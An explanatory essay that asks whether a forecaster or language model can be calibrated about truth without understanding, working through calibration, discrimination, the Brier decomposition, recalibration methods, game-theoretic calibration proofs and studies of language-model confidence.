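# Can a system be calibrated about truth without understanding?

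## What do "calibrated" and "understanding" mean?

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain, on about 30% of the days to which she gave 30%, and so on. The same standard applies to anything that assigns probabilities to statements, including a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic on a wide range of multiple-choice questions and found the largest ones well calibrated, provided the options were labelled with letters.

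A weather forecaster knows what rain is, but it is much less clear whether a program that predicts text has to understand a sentence to accurately estimate the probability that it is true. It may have to, or surface clues, such as the sentence's topic, its style and how often people have written something like it, may be enough for good guesses without any understanding. Part of the difficulty is that people use "calibrated" for two different abilities and "understanding" for at least three.

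### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated over a set of questions when, for every probability p that it states,

P(correct | stated probability p) = p.

A system is calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the answers to which it gave probability p are right. A claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without the set of questions it covers, because the result can change with the set. Suppose a model puts 80% on each of 100 answers, 50 about geography and 50 about chemistry, and gets 35 of the geography answers and 45 of the chemistry answers right. It is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, but it is overconfident on geography, where 70% of its answers are right, and underconfident on chemistry, where 90% are right.

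Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by stated probability and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the stated probability. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and share correct, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in each. The result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

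Neither device measures whether the forecasts are useful. Take 100 statements, of which 50 are true. Forecaster A gives every statement 50%. Forecaster B gives 90% to 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are true. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero, but anyone who had to act on the statements would use B's forecasts and ignore A's. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) makes the same point about a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is no better calibrated than one who says 50% every day.

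B differs from A in discrimination, the ability to give true statements (or right answers) higher scores than false ones. Forecasting researchers call closely related quantities resolution or refinement, and psychologists who study confidence use the term sensitivity. The usual measure in machine learning is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A gives every statement the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. With B, the true statement scores higher 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and ties another 18%, so B's AUC is 0.90. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a forecaster C sorted the statements exactly as B does but gave the two groups 70% and 30%, its AUC would also be 0.90, but its expected calibration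 error would be 0.20, compared with 0 for B.

The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A is always off by 0.5, so it scores 0.25. B is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 the tenth time, so it scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. If a statement has a chance q of being true and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

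Similar algebra, applied to each group of statements that got the same forecast, splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of statements assigned that probability that proved true. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the base rate, which is the overall share of true statements. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. If half the statements are true, uncertainty is 0.25 regardless of the forecaster's skill.

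| Forecaster | States | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C | 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Foster and Hart merge resolution and uncertainty into a single refinement score, the variance that remains among statements with the same forecast. They describe forecasting as sorting items into bins and then labelling each bin. Bad labels are easy to fix in hindsight. Once C's record is in, anyone can change its 70% label to 90%. Relabelling can't fix bad sorting, though. A has only one bin, so no new label would turn it into B. Foster and Hart therefore say that a forecaster's expertise lies in the sorting.

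Good discrimination shows that a forecaster has some information that goes along with truth, but that information need not concern what the statements say. Suppose B cannot read the language of the statements, but knows which of two filing cabinets each came from, and that 90% of the statements in the first cabinet are true and 10% of those in the second. B would get exactly the scores in the table.

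### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a three-token vocabulary. After "The dog chased", scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

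Temperature is a number by which the program divides the scores before it converts them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.659 to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes how, close to 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token and the choice becomes deterministic. Within a single prediction, temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking, much as C relabelled B's groups.

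Training has two stages. In the first, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model and, at each point, adjust its internal settings slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability another time. The result is a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ingredients: worked examples of instructions and responses, human preferences between answers, and, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. After post-training, the token probabilities need not follow the frequencies of ordinary text, because the developers have rewarded something other than matching them.

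### Likely to be true and likely to be written

A base model's probabilities are about text, which makes "calibrated" ambiguous in another way. Suppose that 70 of every 100 passages containing the words "humans use only" continue with "ten percent of their brains". A model that gives "ten" a probability of 70% at that point is perfectly calibrated to what people write, but 70% is far too high as an estimate of whether the claim is true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) says that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective because it is false. A prediction that people will write a false claim is defective only if they don't write it.

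Even where people write only the truth, the probability of a string of words differs from the probability that it is true, because one truth has many wordings. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", both correct answers to the same question. The two strings split the probability, so neither string's share is the chance that the answer is right. Lettered options avoid this problem because a single token stands for each answer. The researchers then check whether the answers agree with "accepted truth in the wider world", which is close enough to truth for settled trivia but may not be for contested questions.

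A language model can get a task wrong because the correct answer is unlikely as text. In an experiment by McCoy and colleagues (2024), reviewed by van Duijn and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a probable English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, although the decoding rule was the same. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still varies with how probable the solution is.

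A system trained to predict text could still track truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the opposite conclusion wrongly infers how a system works from what its training aimed at. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than true belief, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A record of what is true may likewise help a language model predict what people will write. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis worth taking seriously and leave open whether it is true of any model.

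### Three senses of "understanding"

Specialists do not agree on what "understanding" means. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, which van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half accepted that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Narrower senses of the word are easier to argue about, particularly when each has a test.

**Semantic understanding** means treating statements according to what they say. Rewording a statement tests for this, because a paraphrase should get the same probability as the original, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. B with the filing cabinets fails this test if someone adds the negations of the first cabinet's statements to that cabinet, since B gives the negations 90% and only 10% of them are true. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the term extensionality for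 the underlying requirement that probabilities attach to events and not to their descriptions.

Rewording also helps to rule out memorised strings. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) looked at sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that". People find these sentences absurd, and most of the tested models ranked them as people do. Rephrasing the second half or putting other material between the halves did not make the models accept the sentences more readily, so familiarity with one fixed string is a poor explanation.

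Models have more trouble with negation. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked small open models for the probability of a claim and, in a separate request, for the probability of its complement, with every other probability in the request flipped to match. On 2,304 requests taken from a simulated exchange of opinions, one model, Qwen3-4B, gave answers that added up to 1.18 on average. Imel and Qi then built 24 artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The answers of all three models they tested failed to add up to one there too, and the discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the shift produced by a paraphrase. Many individual pairs still added up to exactly one, including 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs when it was given the evidence. Larger models may do better, since *Beyond Calibration* (2026) mentions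 near-perfect results for GPT-5 on pairs of this kind.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the same sort of inconsistency in money, as the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Their method doesn't require knowing how events turned out, so it works on forecasts that can't be scored yet. They found substantial inconsistency in probabilities for events drawn from stock returns, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse.

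However, consistency alone proves little. Forecaster A passes every such test, since 50% and 50% add up to 100%. *Beyond Calibration* gives a similar example for questions with three possible labels, in which a system that answers 1/3 for every label and 2/3 for every complement satisfies all the identities but provides no information about the item. Calibration does not guarantee consistency either. A forecaster who used B's numbers for the original 100 statements and A's flat 50% for their negations would be calibrated on both sets, but every pair of forecasts would add up to 140% or 60%.

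Herrmann and Levinstein describe an **internal representation of truth** as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag in working out what to write. The tag would be in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output, which researchers can read and alter. They set four requirements, each a matter of degree. The tag should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, it should stay coherent when sentences are reworded or logically combined, it should work uniformly across subjects such as cities and numbers, and the model should actually use it.

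The requirement of use matters because properties other than truth can meet the other requirements. "Believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable online" coincide with truth on almost any list of settled facts, and they can also pass approximate tests of coherence. To check for use, researchers change the representation and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine flipping a model's tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the tag. The method has worked for simpler representations than truth. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a record of the board in its activations and edited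 that record, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

**Self-knowledge** is information that a system has about its own abilities beyond what an observer could infer from the question. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish between asking a model whether a given answer is correct, which is a question about the world, and asking whether it will be able to answer, which is a question about the model. They concede that a model could do well at the latter merely by learning "how hard is this question in general?" A test of self-knowledge therefore has to compare the model with an outsider, such as a second model, that sees the same questions and the first model's past results. Both predict which questions the first model will get right, and it shows self-knowledge only to the extent that its predictions are better than the outsider's. Similarly, a student who expects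 to do badly on the Treaty of Utrecht because she skipped that chapter is using knowledge about herself, whereas she could expect to do badly on an exam's hard questions just by knowing about exams.

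## Can a forecaster that knows nothing about its subject be calibrated?

Forecaster A, who gave each of 100 statements a 50% chance of being true, was calibrated without reading any of them. A language model that gets 70% of a certain kind of question right could likewise add "I'm 70% sure" to every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated on those questions, but readers couldn't use its stated confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

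A forecaster that knows nothing else about its subject still needs to know the base rate to be calibrated. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day in a desert is badly miscalibrated. She can find the base rate by counting rainy days, which takes no meteorology, but she also has to assume that the rate will stay about the same. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) stresses that the counting and the assumption are independent. Anyone can calculate how often a basketball player has made her free throws, but the count doesn't show that the rate will last.

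For some targets, a forecaster doesn't even need to know the base rate. Suppose she must name a ceiling for each day's temperature, and her ceilings must hold on 90% of days. She can name an infinitely high temperature on nine days out of ten and an infinitely low one on the tenth. Her ceilings will hold 90% of the time in any climate, and she needs no temperature data to set them. Perdomo and Recht use an algorithm of this kind to show how easy some measures of forecasting are to game.

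### Relabelling the scores

Recalibration starts from scores that do vary from answer to answer. Suppose a model has answered 2,000 questions, giving half of its answers a score of 0.99 and half a score of 0.90. It got 70% of the first group right and 50% of the second. A clerk who has the scores and the marks can recalibrate the scores by replacing 0.99 with 0.70 and 0.90 with 0.50. This lowers the Brier score on the first group from 0.294 to 0.21.

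This method is called histogram binning. When the scores are continuous, the clerk sorts them into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that the clerk can then recalibrate a new answer by looking up its score in a table.

Platt scaling uses a curve instead of a table. It converts a score p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), then multiplies by a slope, adds an intercept and converts back. The log-odds of 0.99 and 0.90 are 4.60 and 2.20. A slope of 0.353 and an intercept of −0.776 turn these into 0.85 and 0, the log-odds of 0.70 and 0.50. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature. A temperature of 5.4 lowers 0.99 to 0.70 but 0.90 only to 0.60.

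| Model's score | Share right | Histogram binning | Platt scaling | Temperature of 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In practice, researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of marked answers, as *CalArena* (2026) describes. Log loss is another proper scoring rule, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

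Scores as lopsided as those in the example do occur. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model that can read images, on samples of bowel tissue. On the 8,003 images set aside for recalibration, the model never stated a confidence below 90%. Its log-odds added up to 16,336 over the wrong answers and 10,947 over the right ones. Temperature scaling has no good setting in such a case, because raising the temperature keeps lowering the log loss as every confidence approaches 50%. Platt scaling and binning can bring the confidences below 50%.

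The clerk sees only a column of scores and a column of marks, so the questions could be in a language he can't read. Whoever did the marking had to know the answers, but the clerk uses the marks only to calculate one frequency for each bin. Simple tables like this do about as well as fitted curves. When *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) recalibrated language models' token probabilities, the remaining calibration error was 0.090 with histogram binning, 0.085 with Platt scaling and 0.102 with temperature scaling.

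The clerk can't tell apart answers that have the same score. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. Binning can reverse the order of two bins if the answers in the higher one were right less often, but it gives all the answers within a bin the same number. Temperature scaling is a partial exception when a question has many options, because it uses the probabilities of all the options and not just the winner's. In one group of decisions in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the median confidence was 0.999 before temperature scaling, which spread the middle 80% of the answers between 0.41 and 0.93. The extra information came from the model, though, and the person recalibrating still didn't need to read the questions.

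All of this depends on the frequencies staying the same. Foster and Hart (2021) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that a table that corrects today's forecasts may be wrong for next year's. A traveller who has learned that "70%" means 40% in a certain city may find that it means something else on his second visit.

### Forecasting against an adversary

A forecaster can be calibrated even if the frequencies change constantly. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather to spoil the forecaster's record.

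*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes a game played in daily rounds. Each day the forecaster picks a lottery over forecasts, for example a one-in-four chance of announcing 40% and a three-in-four chance of announcing 50%. Nature sees the lottery, remembers all the earlier forecasts and outcomes, and sets the chance of rain. Then the forecaster draws her forecast from the lottery, it rains or stays dry, and both players see the results before the next round. The game treats Nature as an adversary because a method that works against an adversary works on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, whether or not the sequence has a pattern.

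A forecaster can't guarantee that she will be calibrated whatever happens unless she chooses her forecasts partly at random. In the early 1980s, Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster who follows the rules of probability must be certain that she will be well calibrated. He doubted that any such forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved him right in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* by letting the true chance of rain depend on the forecast so that the two never agree.

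In the simplest version of the counterexample, which goes back to Oakes and Dawid, it rains exactly when the forecast is at most 50%. It always rains when the forecaster says 30% and never when she says 80%, so those forecasts are off by 70 and 80 points, and every forecast is off by at least 50. Such weather is possible for any deterministic forecasting method, because the method and the history together determine tomorrow's forecast. The philosopher Belot notes that she fails even a test with only two bins, one for forecasts of 50% or more and one for the rest.

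Drawing the forecast at random takes away the advantage of an adversary who controls the weather. The adversary has to choose the weather before the draw, so they can't make it rain on exactly those days when the announced chance of rain is low.

### Hart's proof that the forecaster can win

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can make her calibration error as small as she likes. They first circulated the result in 1991 but took seven years to publish it, because several journals rejected it out of hand, saying it couldn't be true. The economist Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995 while listening to Foster lecture, and *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2023) gives a full version.

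Start by limiting the forecaster to a grid of N forecasts. With N = 10 they are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, so every probability is within 5 points of a permitted one. The game lasts T days, and at the end the forecaster pays a penalty equal to her calibration error:

K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |share of rainy days − d|,

where the sum runs over the permitted forecasts d, and n(d) is the number of days on which she announced d.

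Now suppose that the forecaster knows Nature's plan, which may involve dice but fixes the chance of rain on each day, given what has happened so far. She rounds that chance to the nearest permitted forecast and announces it. Her calibration error then comes only from rounding and luck. Rounding adds at most 5 points. Luck adds about 5 more if the game lasts 1,000 days and she uses each forecast on 100 of them, because the number of rainy days out of 100 has a standard deviation of at most 5. In general, rounding adds at most 1/(2N) and luck at most ½√(N/T), even if she uses some forecasts more than others. Once T reaches N³, the two add up to at most 1/N, which is 10 points in the example.

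A forecaster who knows the odds ought to be calibrated, but von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that she can be calibrated without knowing them. The theorem applies to two-player games in which each player has a finite number of strategies and may choose among them at random. If a player has a reply to every strategy of her opponent that keeps her penalty below some level, the theorem guarantees that she also has a single strategy that keeps it below that level against all of them. The forecaster therefore has a randomized strategy whose expected calibration error over 1,000 days is at most 10 points whatever Nature's plan is, and she can use it without knowing that plan or anything else about the weather.

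Having a good reply to every plan doesn't usually mean having one reply that is good against every plan. Hart's comparison is that every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of every child. The minimax theorem makes the step valid if the game is finite and the players can choose by lottery, and both conditions are necessary. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, every number has a winning reply but no number beats all the others, because there are infinitely many numbers. The grid and the fixed number of days make the forecaster's game finite. In matching pennies, a player who knows the other's choice can always win, but one who must commit to heads or tails, like a forecaster without a lottery, can't be sure of anything.

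A finer grid allows a smaller error but takes longer. To guarantee an average error of 1 point, this method needs a million days. A forecaster who never changes the grid can't reduce the error to zero. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows that Nature can repeatedly raise the error to a quarter of the distance between neighbouring forecasts.

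Hart's proof shows that a winning strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Foster and Hart's paper on forecast-hedging gives a simple one. For each permitted forecast, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days on which she has used it minus the number it implied. If some forecast has a gap of zero, she announces that forecast. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower of which has had more rain than it implied and the higher less, and picks one at random, favouring the one whose gap is closer to zero.

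Suppose that on days when she said 40% there have been three more rainy days than expected (a gap of +3), and on days when she said 50% there has been one fewer (a gap of −1). She announces 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾. Write a = 1 if it rains and a = 0 if it doesn't. Her record gets worse if today's error has the same sign as the gap it adds to, so the quantity to watch is the gap times today's error, which on average is

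¼ × 3 × (a − 0.4) + ¾ × (−1) × (a − 0.5) = 0.075.

The weather, a, cancels out, and the remainder is small because the two forecasts are close together. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, since the procedure only tidies up the past record and makes no prediction about tomorrow. The procedure would work equally well on a list of unrelated yes-or-no events. They suggest this makes it less mysterious that election forecasters and the volunteer "superforecasters" in geopolitical tournaments are well calibrated, though they don't claim that these people consciously follow such a rule.

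### What the theorem leaves out

The forecaster has to find out whether it rained before she makes her next forecast, because she bases her forecasts only on past outcomes. A language model taking a multiple-choice test normally gets no feedback on its answers between questions. The theorem therefore can't explain why the models Kadavath and colleagues tested were calibrated.

The guarantee also covers only averages over long runs. It sets no limit on the error of any particular forecast, and the average error falls slowly. For more than two decades, the best guarantee was that the total calibration error over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3), the same rate as in Hart's proof. Dagan and colleagues improved on this in 2025 by an unspecified amount, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent from 0.6667 to 0.6629.

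Most importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee discrimination. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) puts the result in terms of a sender who can make calibrated forecasts of a process without knowing anything about it. In a setting with constant feedback, someone who sees only the calibration record can't tell such a sender from an expert.

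Calibrated forecasts have some value even when they come from an ignorant forecaster. A traveller who packs an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70% can use the same rule in any city whose forecasts are calibrated. Foster and Hart (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. In the long run, people who take calibrated forecasts at face value and act accordingly could not have done noticeably better with any other rule for turning those forecasts into actions, though they might have done much better with other forecasts.

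### Expertise as sorting

Anyone can be calibrated, so Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that calibration is the wrong test of an expert. They propose the Brier score, which also depends on how well the forecaster separates days with different chances of rain. Suppose rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days. After a dry day and then a wet one, the chance of rain is 90%, and after a dry day and two wet ones it is 10%. A forecaster who notices this can put the two kinds of day into separate bins, and the variance within each bin is 0.09. If she puts all the days in one bin and half of them are wet, the variance is 0.25.

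Foster and Hart show that when an expert sorts well but labels badly, as forecaster C did, the clerk can correct her labels as the forecasts come in. Each time she announces a number, he replaces it with the share of rainy days among the earlier days on which she announced that number. In the long run, his Brier score is at least as good as hers would have been with perfect labels. This holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even one chosen by an adversary. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, because the clerk beats the expert by the full amount of her calibration error.

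The clerk supplies all of the calibration but none of the expertise. This is a good reason to look for evidence of knowledge in discrimination, although discrimination doesn't give a single ranking of all forecasters. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom discriminates at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another proper scoring rule. The value of a forecaster's discrimination depends partly on which mistakes matter most.

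### Sorting without assumptions

*Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (Vovk, 2018) gives an algorithm that achieves both calibration and what Vovk calls resolution while assuming nothing about how the outcomes arise. This seems to challenge the idea that good sorting takes expertise, though Vovk uses "resolution" in a slightly different sense from the Brier decomposition. In his sense, forecasts have good resolution if the average forecast matches the observed frequency among cases with similar data, such as all days with a low barometer.

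The algorithm receives some data about each case before its forecast and the outcome afterwards. It uses a kernel, a formula that measures how similar two cases are from both their data and their forecasts. To choose today's forecast, the algorithm looks for a probability p at which the weighted sum of its past errors (outcome minus forecast) is zero. A past case gets more weight the more it would resemble today's if today's forecast were p. If there is no such p, the algorithm forecasts 100% when events in similar cases have been more frequent than it forecast, and 0% when they have been less frequent. A small extra term pulls the forecast towards 50%.

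Vovk proves that the errors nearly cancel within every group of cases that the kernel can pick out. After N forecasts, the errors in a group add up to at most a constant times √N, so the average error goes to zero in any group that keeps growing in proportion to N. The algorithm doesn't need to randomize its forecasts, and the proof holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Oakes's counterexample doesn't apply because the kernel changes gradually. It treats forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% as almost the same, so an adversary gains nothing by making it rain after one and not the other.

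In the town where it rains every other day, if the data include whether the date is odd or even, the algorithm's forecasts move towards 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones. The same approach works for the example of 100 statements in two filing cabinets, if many more such statements arrive in random order, each followed by its truth value. Given only each statement's cabinet number, the algorithm ends up with forecasts close to B's 90% and 10%. It then matches B in discrimination as well as calibration, even though nobody has read a statement.

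By Vovk's measures, the algorithm can do better than the true probabilities. In the simplest case, where the kernel treats all cases as equally similar, Vovk's forecaster gives 50% on the first day and afterwards forecasts the previous day's outcome with full confidence. The sum of its errors never exceeds one half. With a fair coin, a forecaster who correctly says 50% each time will typically be about 50 heads off after 10,000 tosses. Yet Vovk's forecaster has a Brier score of about 0.5 on the coin, twice as bad as the score from always saying 50%. Vovk calls it a puzzle that algorithms like his can beat the true probabilities on calibration and resolution, since the true probabilities must surely be better in some other way. He leaves open what that way is in general. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes a related trick for a forecaster who knows the coin is fair. She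 says 50% for the first half of the tosses, then shades her forecasts slightly towards whichever side has come up too often, until the surplus is gone.

The algorithm's knowledge comes from the outcomes, the data and the kernel. The outcomes supply the frequencies, as they did for the clerk. The data and the kernel determine which cases the algorithm can tell apart, and someone has to choose them. If the calendar is missing from the data, the forecasts for the town with alternating rain may stay at 50% forever without violating the guarantee. Perdomo and Recht make the same point about all such methods, saying that their forecasts are only as good as the features and comparison rules people give them. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two forecasters who pass a sufficiently strict calibration test must agree in the long run, but what they agree on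 depends on the information they used.

When the forecasts are about statements, the data could be a cabinet number, the length of the sentence or a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. Vovk's algorithm handles all of these in the same way. If the encoding places paraphrases close together and statements far from their negations, the algorithm's forecasts could pass the tests of semantic understanding. But whatever produced the encoding would already have recognised the paraphrases.

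## Why do a language model's probabilities match how often it is right?

Unlike Vovk's algorithm, a language model gets no feedback during a test, but during training the text supplied the correct next token after every prediction. The models that Kadavath and colleagues tested had trained on 850 billion tokens. Their calibration on tests may result from this feedback.

### What next-token training rewards

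The penalty in this training is the log loss on each token. It is 0.105 if the model gave the right token a probability of 90%, and 2.303 if the model gave it 10%. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Suppose that a half-trained model often gives its favourite next token 90%, but the text continues with that token only 70% of the time. If all the other tokens count as a single alternative, the model's average loss is

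−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76,

and it would fall to 0.61 if the model gave the token 70% instead. Training finds this improvement through small adjustments. If the score of the favourite token goes up slightly, the loss changes at a rate equal to the token's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the favourite came next and 0 if it didn't. Over the overconfident predictions this rate averages 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A higher score would therefore raise the loss, so training lowers it, and keeps doing so until the favourite comes next as often as the model predicts.

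Training adjusts the model's probabilities much as the clerk relabels scores, using only probabilities and outcomes. But the outcomes are the tokens that people wrote, so calibration to the text is calibration about truth only where the text is mostly right.

### Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions

Multiple-choice quizzes are a favourable case for calibration because each answer is a single letter and published answer keys are usually correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Calibration generally improved with model size, and also when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Across the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, they saw no clear relation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration there.

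A model can do well on multiple-choice quizzes by comparing the options with each other, without judging whether any of them is true. To test this, researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse because even the largest model chose it too rarely. When they instead showed the model one proposed answer and asked whether it was true, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

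They then used the same format to have models grade their own answers. After a model answered a question, they asked it whether its answer was true. P(True) is the probability it gave to "True". When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

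OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts from before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, while the post-trained model's clearly does not.

### Answers in the model's own words

When a model answers in its own words, the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a function, B, to assign each wording to a group, then add up the probabilities within each group. If B groups by meaning and the question is "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group and "It's Lyon" into another.

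Sampling estimates each group's total probability. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean Paris, the model's semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if the most common meaning is correct on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

Training never rewards this directly, because no token stands for a group. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that log loss rewards it all the same. Take the questions on which a model's semantic confidence is c, and let a be the share of them on which the top group is correct. Multiply the probability of every answer in the top group by e^t, where t is a small positive or negative number, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. The average log loss then changes by

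ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t.

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, the model's confidence minus its accuracy. If the model is 70% confident but right 60% of the time, the slope is positive, so a small negative t lowers the loss. The best t brings the confidence down to exactly 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. If c equals a, no value of t lowers the loss.

In Theorem 7, Nakkiran and colleagues prove, for all levels of confidence at once, that a model is calibrated over the groups if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its log loss. They call the latter property local loss optimality. The theorem holds for any B, including one that groups answers by their first letter, so the proof doesn't depend on what the answers mean.

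### Which corrections a model can learn

Theorem 7 doesn't show that real models are calibrated, since training might never find a correction that would help. The argument therefore needs to assume that training leaves no easy improvements unused, and it needs a reason to think that these particular corrections are easy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that they are easy if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers will be distributed over the groups.

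The model needs this prediction because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it should multiply the probability of every Paris answer by 0.64 and leave Lyon answers unchanged. An answer that opens with "Paris" is certain to be a Paris answer, so the factor for that first token is 0.64. If an answer that opens with "It's" is equally likely to end in Paris or Lyon, the factor for "It's" is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.82. To find these factors, the model must estimate how likely each opening is to lead to Paris. It also needs its overall confidence in Paris, which determines the size of the correction.

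Only Theorem 7 has a complete proof. For the assumption about training, the paper relies on a weaker result by Błasiok and colleagues (2024). Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves none of those corrections worth making. For the claim about ease, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the correction if it receives the model's chances of ending up in the top group. So the correction is easy to represent, but it could still be hard to learn. The argument as a whole is a conjecture, which they test by experiment.

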